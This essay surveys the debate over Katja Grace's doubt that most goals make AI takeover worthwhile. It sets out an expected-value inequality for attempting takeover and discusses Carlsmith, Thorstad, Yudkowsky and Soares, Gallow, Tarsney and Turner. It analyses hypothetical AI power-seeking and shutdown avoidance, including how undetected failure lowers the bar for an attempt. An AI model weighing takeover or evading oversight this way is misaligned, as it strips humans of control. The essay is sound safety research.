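# Katja Grace's doubt that most goals give an AI reason to take over the universe

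## What does Katja Grace doubt, and which argument is she answering?

Katja Grace is a researcher who founded AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level artificial intelligence might arrive and how it would affect the world. She published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* on the project's site on 31 August 2022. It also appeared on 14 October on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal debate about AI risk. The post lists gaps she sees in the usual argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a risk of human extinction or of a loss about as complete and permanent. In a short section headed "Unclear that many goals realistically incentivise taking over the universe", she grants that control over everything would help with almost any goal. But she doubts that this gives an agent much reason to pursue such control, because it is so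 hard to achieve.

Grace had been looking for weak points in the argument for some time. A year earlier, she had discussed the case for catastrophe and the counterarguments with Filan (2021) in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. By a "gap" she means a part of the argument that she does not know how to fill, though somebody else may be able to, or may already have done so in writings she has not read. The takeover section is therefore best read as a request for a missing step, not as a proof that AI systems would leave humans in charge.

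### The case in three steps

Grace pieced the case together from conversations among people who worry about AI risk and from her own reading. "Superhuman" here means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her outline runs roughly as follows:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is worth money, training may produce it without anyone intending to, and a system with some of it may come under pressure to acquire more.
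2. The outcomes such systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans, either quickly or by gradually accruing power and resources.

The second step needs the most support, and Grace lists three reasons for it. The first is that nobody knows how to give an AI system human goals, and failed attempts are likely to produce goals that conflict intensely with human ones. This is partly because value may be "fragile", so that an agent with merely similar values would create a future worth almost nothing, and partly because most goals produce "convergent incentives for controlling everything". The second is that disastrous goals can be useful for a while. A system whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue might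 serve the company well until it had the means to pursue revenue at society's expense. The third is that training may produce unintended goals, which in Grace's outline would be deadly for the same reasons as goals that are slightly wrong. The claim about convergent incentives therefore supports both the first and third reasons.

### Why a goal might lead to control of everything

The claim is easiest to state for an idealised agent called a utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility U(*o*) of each outcome *o* by P(*o* | *a*), the probability it assigns to that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent always takes the action with the highest. No physical system does this exactly,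 because the computation is intractable. Grace puts real systems on a rough spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and, far along it, a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, rather than only as a means to something else. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently capable goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, more or less whatever their designers had built them to do. Nick Bostrom generalized the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Under this thesis, called instrumental convergence, means such as survival, resources and power are useful for very different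 final goals.

Grace gives an example of how this leads to conflict. One person wants all things to be red, and another wants all things to be cubes. Their goals seem compatible, since all things could be red cubes. But painting and cutting both take energy, and if each project might fail for lack of it, each person has a reason to get energy before the other does. They conflict only over the energy they both need. If one of the two is humanity and the other is a utility maximiser, many goals that sound harmless begin to look deadly.

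AI takeover usually means that one or more AI systems gain control over the world against human wishes. Grace writes of taking over "the universe", though within two paragraphs she also writes of taking over the world and of annihilating humanity. These aims may not require the same effort. A commenter on her post objected that only a very ambitious goal would call for taking over the universe, while a much simpler one might warrant destroying humanity. Grace's question still applies to the other two aims, but writing "the universe" makes the undertaking sound more hopeless.

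### Romance and the price of the universe

One of Grace's goals is some good romance, and she guesses that trying to take over the universe is not the best way to get it. She thinks the same is true of many of her other goals. As evidence, she says that she spends much of her time pursuing her goals but puts hardly any of that effort into seizing control of everything. She allows that this could be a mistake.

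Grace concedes that having the universe for free would help in her romantic pursuits, and that all her goals of this kind involve "some interest" in taking it over. She therefore accepts instrumental convergence as far as power is concerned, but she denies that anything practical follows for most goals, because taking over the universe is "super duper duper expensive and hard". She says it is a "quantitative empirical question" whether takeover is the best way to advance a particular goal, and that for human goals the answer is virtually always "not remotely".

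People's failure to plot world domination is slightly ambiguous evidence that it isn't worth their while. Most people would think it wrong, and most never consider it, so their restraint doesn't by itself show that they weighed the effort against the benefit. But Grace hardly needs that evidence in the human case, because nobody disputes that a woman looking for a partner would do better to go on dates than to try to take over the world.

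Grace then reconstructs her opponents' answer to the harder question of why AI should be different. In her account, they argue that an AI system would only have to annihilate humanity to take over the world, and that it is far better placed than she is to do that and to survive the end of human civilisation afterwards. Grace agrees that takeover is probably easier for such a system, but asks whether it is easier by enough to move the plan from "laughably unhelpful" to "obviously always the best move". She calls this another quantitative empirical question, and does not estimate what a superhuman system would give up or gain by taking over.

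Those two phrases differ a lot in meaning. Takeover might become a real option for an AI system and still be worse than trade, persuasion, or doing the job it was given. It might also be the best plan for a few goals and a poor one for the rest. Someone defending the basic case could fairly object that "always" is too strong a requirement, since the case might need only one system that is able to take over and for which takeover is the best move once. But the outline makes a claim about *most* goals, so a defender who relies on a few dangerous ones has given up part of the claim Grace questions.

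For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if the gap mattered. In her scenario for this gap, superintelligent AI systems pursue their goals and often achieve them fairly well, with results that are somewhat bad for human thriving but not lethal. Some of them maximise Amazon's market share "within broad legality". Everyone buys huge amounts from Amazon and people often wonder whether it is too much, but killing all humans never looks like the best way to sell more.

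The system in this example has the same kind of goal as the revenue-maximising system in her outline of the basic case, but the outcome is the opposite because seizing power never becomes worthwhile. The example would be clearer without the words about legality, however, because a system that keeps even broadly within the law already has a reason not to murder its customers, regardless of what it would lose by doing so.

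### What the doubt rests on

Grace's takeover section relies on how hard it would be to take over the universe, so it applies even to agents that would always want more resources. She makes little use of the separate argument that a goal like romance needs few resources. She concedes that having the universe would help her romantic goals if taking it over required no effort, which she would have no reason to do if she thought those goals had no use for it. She discusses limited goals elsewhere. A footnote to her remarks on utility maximisation excepts agents with "an easily satiable utility function" and agents who care only about the near future, and a separate section, "Short-term goals", discusses the latter.

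It also differs from her doubts about whether AI systems will be utility maximisers. There she imagines systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible but never build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers didn't give them that kind of behaviour. Walmart's systems don't search for such plans, whereas Amazon's would reject them as bad value however thoroughly they searched. This fits Grace's description of a near-maximiser, an advanced thermostat that seizes "well-priced opportunities" and presumably passes up the rest.

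Grace oddly places her section on takeover under her objections to the third step, among reasons to doubt that AI could overpower humanity. The sections around it are about ability. She suggests, for instance, that human power may come more from shared knowledge and cooperation than from individual intelligence, and that people with good AI tools may not fall far behind AI agents. The takeover section is about motive, so it bears on the second step, particularly the premise that most goals give convergent incentives to control everything. Joseph Carlsmith's longer version of the case separates motive from ability. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad gives one of its premises as the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and the next as the claim that this problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity. Grace's doubt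 applies to the first of these two premises.

Still, her classification makes some sense. The weaker AI systems are compared with everyone who would resist them, the harder takeover would be, so limits on their ability also weaken their motive. An agent that expected to win easily would have a motive to take over that a weaker agent with the same goal lacked.

### Her verdict, and what she has said since

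Grace ends the post by guessing that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein were among those who published replies.

When van der Merwe and Stafforini interviewed Grace for the newsletter *Future Matters* around New Year 2023, she put the probability of doom from AI at about 7%, or maybe 10%. A few months later, in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she recalled an earlier estimate of 19% and thought it might have risen since. Both are rough estimates for the whole chain of reasoning, and neither gives the separate probability that takeover would be worthwhile for an AI system. She did not describe any of her counterarguments as decisive.

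She did not return to romance or to how hard it would be to take over the universe in either interview. The podcast's published outline lists the question "Is power-seeking always instrumentally useful?", but it never comes up in the conversation. She did repeat the complaint behind her argument in more general terms, telling van der Merwe and Stafforini that the case needs to be more quantitative in almost every part, and that people around her tend to expect a thing to be "either infinitely intense or zero". Her question about how much easier takeover would be for AI is a specific instance of that complaint.

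Most of her own hope does not seem to rest on the takeover argument, either. In both conversations she talked at length about the chance that AI systems will end up with values fairly close to human ones, and on the podcast she said she feels most hopeful on the question of whether AI goals will be bad. Her answers in *AI Probability Trees*, another interview, suggest the same. She expected agentic AI to achieve its goals in 90% of worlds, but expected most AI-controlled resources to serve bad goals in only half of the worlds with such agents.

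Later pages from AI Impacts mostly leave the argument out. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give three selected counterarguments to the case from competent agents with bad goals, and none is about the difficulty of takeover. A fuller wiki page with Grace as its primary author, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, last modified in September 2024, keeps the premise that most goals produce convergent incentives, now for "knowledge, zealous global reach and for power-seeking". It adds that goals which keep behaviour very constrained are unlikely to be valuable, and so unlikely to be built. The page does list "how easily and cheaply the systems can cause destruction" among the quantities that matter. Its revenue example also describes an AI system with no regard for ethics beyond "laws that are still too expensive to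 break", where "still" suggests that the expense is expected to fall.

None of this is a retraction, and the overall verdict has barely changed. The wiki page calls the argument suggestive but not watertight, while AI Impacts' *Scenario* page on malign AI agents, from July 2024, finds a substantial risk but no strongly compelling argument for it. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, published in May, Grace (2026) recommended a podcast by the journalist Ben Bradford as a version of "my case for AI x-risk". She wrote that a short account of her own was a very high priority that she kept putting off.

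## When is takeover the best way to reach a goal?

Grace calls it a quantitative question whether takeover is the best way to advance a goal, but she does not write the quantities down. Five are enough for a first version. Let *p* be the agent's own estimate of the chance that an attempt at takeover succeeds. *S* is the value of success to its goal, *F* the value of failure, and *C* the cost of making the attempt, which the agent pays either way. *B* is the value of the best alternative, meaning the most the agent can achieve for its goal without attempting takeover. An agent that maximises expected utility attempts takeover only if

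*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *B*

As long as success is better than failure, this amounts to a minimum chance of success:

*p* > (*B* + *C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

In Grace's concession about having the universe for free, "for free" means that *p* is 1 and *C* is 0, so the inequality reduces to *S* > *B*. Instrumental convergence by itself supports only this weaker condition, that the goal would fare better with control than without it. A lower *p* or a higher *C* makes the inequality harder to satisfy. Grace's search for romance satisfies *S* > *B* but not the full inequality.

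### Two goals at the same price

Suppose that a successful takeover achieves the goal completely (*S* = 1), a failed one achieves none of it (*F* = 0), and the attempt itself subtracts 0.02 from the result (*C* = 0.02). The minimum chance of success is then *B* + *C*. An agent that can achieve 95% of its goal without takeover (*B* = 0.95) should attempt takeover only if *p* is above 0.97. Now suppose that another agent's goal keeps benefiting greatly from more resources, and that its best alternative achieves only 1% of what control would bring (*B* = 0.01). That agent should make the attempt if *p* is above 0.03. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

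A takeover attempt with even odds would be foolish for the nearly satisfied agent and an excellent bet for the resource-hungry one, although its difficulty and cost are the same for both. Difficulty alone therefore can't settle Grace's question, because the answer also depends heavily on how well the agent could do without takeover. If a goal is already 99% achieved, the attempt would need a success probability of at least 1.01, so at this cost even certain success would not justify it.

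The minimum can depend heavily on *F*, the value of failure. Setting *F* at zero assumes that a failed attempt forfeits everything, as it might if people shut the system down. If instead nobody notices the failure and the agent can return to its best alternative, it loses only the 0.02. The nearly satisfied agent's minimum then drops from 0.97 to 0.40, so most of its caution came from the risk of losing what it already had. The resource-hungry agent has little to lose, so its minimum falls only from 0.03 to about 0.02.

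Failure could also be worse than achieving nothing, for instance if it provoked people into working against the goal. With *F* at −1, the resource-hungry agent needs about a 0.52 chance of success, which would rule out many attempts that looked attractive before.

### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the decision up in a similar way in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), but he begins with conditions that a system must meet before the comparison matters. In his February 2025 revision, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the choice is whether to "go rogue", which means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, with takeover as the extreme case.

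Some of the conditions concern agency. The system has to be able to search over plans and choose between them, and this planning has to determine what it does. A language model, for example, may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words for their consequences. The system also has to stick to its plan, which people who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail to do. Its search also has to include plans for takeover.

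A search for plans can leave out takeover for two different reasons. Somebody sent to fetch coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if she did. Carlsmith contrasts her with a guiltless sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, although he would consider the robbery very profitable. Grace's imagined Walmart systems, which never look for extreme plans, might be like either of them. If they are like the sociopath, safety depends on the systems continuing to overlook something they would want to do, and Carlsmith finds relying on this more worrying when the system is superintelligent.

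To be motivated to take over, an AI system must have some part that cares about outcomes in the world. Its goal horizon, which is how far into the future outcomes still matter to it, must also be long enough for it to gain power and then use that power. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be.

Carlsmith expects AI developers to build systems that come close to meeting both sets of conditions, because they are trying to make assistants and employees that can carry out a science experiment or run a company. He thinks it much less clear that the incentives will favour going rogue, even for superintelligent agents. Those incentives depend on five factors, and each has a rough counterpart in the inequality:

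| Carlsmith's factor | What it measures | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the best alternative is by the AI's lights | *B* |
| Ambition | How much the AI values the position it would hold after success | *S* |
| Chance of success | The AI's own estimate | *p* |
| Failure aversion | How much the AI dislikes the worlds where it tries and fails | *F* (more aversion means a lower *F*) |
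| Inhibition | How much the AI dislikes what it must do along the way | Part of *C* |

### An employee considers theft

Carlsmith illustrates the factors with an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system to steal money. Her satisfaction is roughly how happy she is with her job and salary. She thinks she has an even chance of succeeding. If she succeeds, she will get about $10 million but have to abandon her normal life, move to another country and assume a new identity. Her ambition is how much she wants the money under those circumstances. Her inhibition is partly her reluctance to lie and steal. If she fails, the hack might just not work and go unnoticed, or the police might catch her.

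At even odds, the inequality becomes *S* − *B* > (*B* − *F*) + 2*C*. Her gain from success, compared with her present life, must exceed her loss from failure plus twice the cost of the attempt. Carlsmith assigns no values to these terms, but an employee who likes her job and her country and dreads prison probably falls far short of this condition, even though $10 million would be useful to her.

As the example of life on the run suggests, *S* has to be the value of the takeover actually available. Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of a kingdom. Someone might be glad to receive a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift, but not want to rule it if the only way to take the throne were to destroy the kingdom with nuclear weapons. An AI system that needed help from systems with different goals would presumably have to share the gains with them, which would also lower *S*.

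The terms should also cover whatever the agent cares about besides the goal that takeover would serve. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip, like a machine in one of Bostrom's thought experiments, but who also wants to spend the next week with her family. A month of hacking and construction would make her slightly surer that the paperclip existed, but she would do better to stay at home with them.

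### Where the formula fits badly

Inhibition matches *C* least well. Carlsmith's 2024 version of inhibition counts only what the AI would dislike doing when its plan succeeds, so strictly it should be multiplied by *p*, and the unpleasantness of failed attempts should be included in *F*. This makes no difference if the agent dislikes the path equally whether the plan succeeds or fails. *C* also includes dislikes that people wouldn't normally call inhibitions. Carlsmith notes that the employee might decide against theft because it sounded stressful and like a lot of work.

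A rule that the agent will not trade off is a bigger problem for the inequality. If *C* is finite, a large enough prize outweighs it, but a person who refuses to kill for money isn't just asking a very high price. Making *C* infinite would give the right answer about murder but absurd answers elsewhere. If every action with a tiny chance of causing a death had infinite expected cost, the agent could hardly drive a car. It is better to exclude plans that break the rule first, then apply the inequality to any takeover plans that remain.

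A clever system with a rule against lying might still find a takeover plan that involves nothing it classes as a lie. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but he thinks that also forbidding manipulation, hacking and anything people would disapprove of at the time might block most routes to takeover, if developers could instil those rules.

Other motives depend on the choice as a whole. Carlsmith mentions a person who avoids an option because choosing it over the other would be greedy. She objects to making that choice, not to either outcome by itself, so her objection doesn't fit naturally into *S* or *B*.

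The inequality also assumes that the agent multiplies values by probabilities and acts on the result, however unlikely success is. If *B* and *C* were each 0.001, with *S* at 1 and *F* at 0, takeover would be the better option at any chance of success above 0.2%. Carlsmith doubts that AI systems must be like this. Ordinary training might leave them uninterested in a 1% chance of taking over the world that required a lot of lying, stealing and murder, even if success would serve one of their long-term goals. His framework doesn't require strict expected-value reasoning, only that the AI give more weight to likelier outcomes. For such an agent, the inequality shows whether each factor favors or disfavors takeover, but not the threshold at which the agent would act.

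### Useful for a goal, or actually pursued?

Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence combines the claim that certain means are useful with the claim that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. He had already drawn this distinction in 2023, in a series on his blog criticising Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

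Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to seek power, is too weak for the argument he is criticising, because it leaves open how much power they will seek. Hoping to receive his salary every month, for example, is a way of pursuing money. The case for existential risk depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

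In terms of the inequality, usefulness means that *S* > *B*. Takeover is the agent's best plan only if the whole inequality holds. A system will adopt that plan only if it also meets something like Carlsmith's conditions on agency, which include having thought of the plan.

Thorstad's bank robbery and Grace's romance illustrate different obstacles. Thorstad supposes that he would get away with the robbery, so neither difficulty nor fear of failure holds him back. He would still refrain if crime became easier, whereas Grace's argument weakens as takeover gets easier. But his example supports her doubt only if AI systems care about something that counts against disempowering people, and the second step of the basic case is that their goals will probably be bad.

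Thorstad answers that bad goals come in degrees. A system that valued green-tea drinking slightly too much would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans (making *C* too small), or value some other goal so highly that an achievable gain outweighed that harm (making *S* − *B* too large). Thorstad doubts that training errors will be this large. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand what is wrong with such plans, but a refusal in a conversation is little evidence of how a much more capable system would weigh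 the harm when it could carry the plan out.

Carlsmith has accepted much of the criticism. In his 2021 report, he argued that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. In 2024 he wrote that arguments for AI risk rarely include a detailed look at the trade-offs facing a system that is not yet arbitrarily powerful, and called his own report "somewhat guilty in this respect". He listed Thorstad among the earlier critics. Replying to a commenter, he agreed that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the report's weakest parts. He also said, fairly, that he had considered benefits and drawbacks from the start. He does discuss them in the report, but his statement of instrumental convergence doesn't require the benefits of takeover to outweigh the drawbacks.

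### The billion-dollar cheque

One passage in the 2021 report does consider whether power is worth the effort of gaining it. The passage bears directly on Grace's comparison with people, although Carlsmith wrote it more than a year before her post. He was answering the objection that many humans plan strategically without being especially hungry for power. He replied that they hold back in their current circumstances: their abilities are roughly those of their peers, laws and social pressure constrain them, and many ways of gaining power would violate their ethics. Most people have little reason to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

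Someone who would never found a company to make a billion dollars might still accept a cheque for that amount. Her goals and her use for the money are the same in both cases, but the cheque is more certain and takes less effort. Her failure to found a company is therefore poor evidence that she would turn the money down if it were easier to get. Similarly, people's failure to plot world domination is poor evidence about an AI system that could achieve it more easily. This undermines the cruder argument that AI systems won't seek power because most people don't. Grace could accept all of this, since her own argument is about whether takeover is worth the effort and risk.

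The cheque example doesn't show that effort and risk explain all human restraint. Robbing a bank harms people, unlike picking up the cheque, and many people who would cross the street for the money would refuse to steal it even if they were certain to escape. Takeover is more like the robbery, so an AI system with firm inhibitions might refuse to take over even when doing so was easy and safe enough to tempt a system without them.

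The example also doesn't show how hard or risky takeover would be for an AI system. Carlsmith chose a cheque because collecting it takes almost no effort or risk, and Grace questions whether takeover would ever be that easy. It would be easier for an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. But if Matthew Barnett's argument from trade is right, the best alternative might be good enough to make even an easy takeover a poor choice. Still, some agents would favour takeover even if it were much harder than crossing the street. With the illustrative numbers for the resource-hungry goal, a one-in-twenty chance of success would be enough.

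## Which kinds of goals would make takeover worthwhile?

In her section "Short-term goals", Grace argues that utility maximisation gives an agent reason to alter the universe drastically only if it cares enough about the distant future. Her example is roughly that someone in the middle of a timed chess game shouldn't leave the board to raise money for better coaching if winning that game matters most to her. Grace doubts that many AI systems will care enough about the distant future. People plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so they may have little economic reason to train systems that look much further. It is also not clear to her that training for short-term goals would produce long-term ones by accident.

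The chess player's goal has a short horizon, but it also has a ceiling, because she can't do better than win. How easily she can get near that ceiling depends on her opponent. She will almost certainly beat a beginner without outside help, but against an equal, help would benefit her a lot, and she lacks only the time to get it. A goal can also have a very short horizon and no ceiling, like making as much money as possible by Friday, or a ceiling and a very long horizon, like keeping one statue standing for a million years.

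In the takeover inequality, a short horizon lowers *S*, the value of success, and a ceiling on how well the goal can be satisfied limits *S* however much power the agent gains. If the agent can get near that ceiling with few resources, then *B*, the value of its best alternative to takeover, is high.

### How long a horizon is long enough?

Jenner and Treutlein replied that people have goals stretching over a hundred years and would try to build AI systems that look that far ahead. They also thought a horizon of a few years was enough to be dangerous. If an AI can take over within a year, and they thought it would need less time than that, then takeover is plausibly the most natural way to achieve its goals for the next few years.

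Whether takeover is worthwhile can depend on how far ahead the agent's goal extends. Suppose takeover takes one year, during which the agent achieves nothing, and afterwards it achieves ten times as much per year as it otherwise would. With a three-year horizon, success is worth 20 years of ordinary achievement and the best alternative is worth 3. If failure is worth nothing, takeover is worthwhile at any chance of success above 15%. With a 13-month horizon, success is worth about 0.8 years and the best alternative about 1.1, so even a guaranteed takeover would not be worthwhile.

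But the factor of ten matters as much as the horizon. If control raised the agent's yearly achievement by only a fifth, then over a three-year horizon a successful takeover would be worth 2.4 and the alternative 3. An agent already close to the most it can achieve would gain this little from control, so a horizon longer than the takeover is necessary but not sufficient.

### Making sure of one paperclip

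In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made enough, so it keeps using resources to make sure. An AI that only had to make one paperclip could do it in a moment with a piece of wire, but its sensors or memory might be faulty, so it might still consider seizing control of everything to make sure.

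Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is 99.99% certain that its paperclip exists and that controlling the world would raise this to 99.9999%. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.9999/0.999999, which means its chance of failure must be below about 1 in 10,000.

But if a takeover fails and people shut the AI down, the paperclip probably survives, so failure might be worth 0.999. The AI then gains 0.000099 if it wins and loses 0.0009 if it fails, so a 90.1% chance of success is enough. A limited goal lowers the gain from control, but it can also lower the loss from a failed attempt, and the minimum chance of success depends on the ratio between the two.

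These figures don't include the downsides of attempting a takeover. The AI can gain only about 0.0001, so if the downsides outweigh that, takeover is a bad plan however likely it is to succeed. Even a slight dislike of lying would be enough to stop the AI.

### Is one open-ended preference enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a real AI would be so easy to satisfy. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare a person's need for oxygen with her wish to improve the world. She stops thinking about oxygen once she has enough, but she could go on improving the world indefinitely, so her preferences as a whole are insatiable. They expect an AI to have many strange preferences, and they argue that if even one of these can never be fully satisfied, the AI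 will prefer to devote all the universe's remaining resources to it.

A preference with a ceiling can have the same effect if the AI is never sure that it has reached the ceiling, or wants to defend what it has until the end of time. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could still build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. Keeping the car red forever is more demanding than making one paperclip, which only has to be made once. Another page of the supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, adds that an AI with any open-ended preference would have more resources to satisfy it if it didn't have to share the universe. Such an AI would therefore want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, which might force it to share. The prospect of a rival also lowers *B*, since people left in charge would be free to build one.

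One open-ended preference is enough to make an AI better off with the universe than without it (*S* > *B*), but that alone doesn't make a takeover attempt worthwhile. Suppose that cooperation fully satisfies 90% of what an AI cares about, and the other 10% is an open-ended preference that gets almost nothing without control. If the AI would lose everything by failing, including what cooperation would have given it, it should attempt takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the open-ended preference made up only 1% of what it cares about, the threshold would be 99%.

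Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a superintelligence that they expect to win, and the risk of losing what it already has would hardly restrain an agent that is nearly certain of winning. Their argument is strong for such an agent. For weaker systems, it matters that a million strange preferences may well include one against killing or disempowering people, as well as an open-ended one. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of chimpanzees is a fair warning against relying on this. Many people care about chimpanzees, but chimpanzees are endangered anyway because people also want land and wood.

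They also argue that an AI with a bounded goal might still be a disaster for humans if the goal is hard to satisfy. It might be satisfied only by a whole solar system or galaxy, and the most straightforward way to get that much would start with Earth's resources.

### What happens if goals are random?

The basic case for AI risk includes the claim that *most* goals give an agent reason to seek control. Philosophers have tried to make this claim precise by asking what an agent with randomly chosen goals would probably do.

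J. Dmitri Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* considers a superintelligent agent called Sia. Each possible world has a score for how well it would satisfy her desires. Gallow draws these scores at random, with the same average for every world and each score independent of the others. Given any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. He proves this for every one-off decision, including whether to conquer the world or leave it alone.

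When Sia has three or more options, some are more likely than others to be her favourite. If an act is certain to bring about one particular world, she desires the act as much as she desires that world, which she may love or hate. If an act might lead to any of a hundred worlds, her desire for it is something like the average of her desires for those worlds, so it will seldom be her favourite or least favourite. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds that she is biased towards keeping her current desires and towards choices that lead to more choices later.

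A bias here means only that Sia picks an option more often than she would by drawing lots. A bias towards further choices is also different from a bias towards survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either stop safely, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with stopping, so an agent with random desires that sticks to a plan will probably play roulette.

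A commenter objected that Gallow's models leave out the kind of action instrumental convergence is about, such as improving technology to be able to do more later. Even if each of any two complete plans is equally likely to be the better one, nearly all of the *best* plans might still begin by improving technology. Gallow replied that more plans begin with power-seeking, but that such plans also leave more to chance. He said he didn't know which effect would be larger.

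A toy example shows where Gallow and the commenter disagree. An agent has ten turns, and on each turn it can move a dial up by one unit or leave it alone. It can also spend the first turn on technology that makes every later move ten units long. Without the technology it can finish anywhere from 0 to 10, and with it at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. If how much the agent likes one position is independent of how much it likes the others, as Gallow assumes, technology only exchanges one set of about ten positions for another. But if the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a target picked at random between 0 and 90, technology helps it in about five cases out of six. Similar outcomes usually have similar value under real goals, so I think the commenter's argument is stronger, though neither assumption settles what an agent would have to give up to get technology or power.

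### Near-absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney gets a more positive result. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more, and is almost certain to choose it if it widens the range in every direction.

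Most real options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power could predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent eliminate any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9.

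This difficulty disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. A successful takeover might give an AI near-absolute power. The formal work therefore gives Grace's opponents solid support for the claim that control would be worth having, but Grace had already conceded that claim.

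Tarsney says that near-absolute power would tempt most of the agents he considers, unless they already had very good prospects without it or seeking it would require great sacrifices. Grace relies on these exceptions. Tarsney leaves to future research how likely a random agent would be to seek power when it had a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. He also points out that one person can have power without taking it from others. If everyone in a group of friends would accept anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

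### From possible goals to trained goals

Thorstad criticises an older and better-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent gets a reward for each state it visits. They show that for most ways of reassigning a given list of rewards among the states, the agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, so under most reassignments the agent does better by avoiding it.

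Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. An agent may want to keep its options open without putting that above everything else, and its options might include benefiting people or saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would go on to accumulate resources in ways that harm others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this conjecture.

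He also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so the danger has an easy technical fix. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on it.

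Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a reshuffled version of them. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her greatly increases the number of ways to reshuffle his values so that they favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

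The same objection applies to any count of goals, unless training picks goals more or less at random. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 possible goals favour takeover. The danger would still be small if training nearly always produced one of the other 100. But if developers rewarded systems for making as much money as possible over many years, training might nearly always produce one of the 900. The count also depends on how goals are divided. Someone who treats wanting paperclips, staples and pens as three goals will get a different answer from someone who treats them as one.

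Assuming random goals is a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows nothing about how an AI system was made, but developers choose its tasks, its data and the behaviour they reward. Tarsney accepts this limit and doesn't claim that real AI goals will be close to random. Thorstad's comparison with himself also has a weakness, because his upbringing gave him firm values. He and his opponents disagree about whether training does the same for an AI system, and no theorem about possible goals will settle that.

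### Would an AI accept payment instead?

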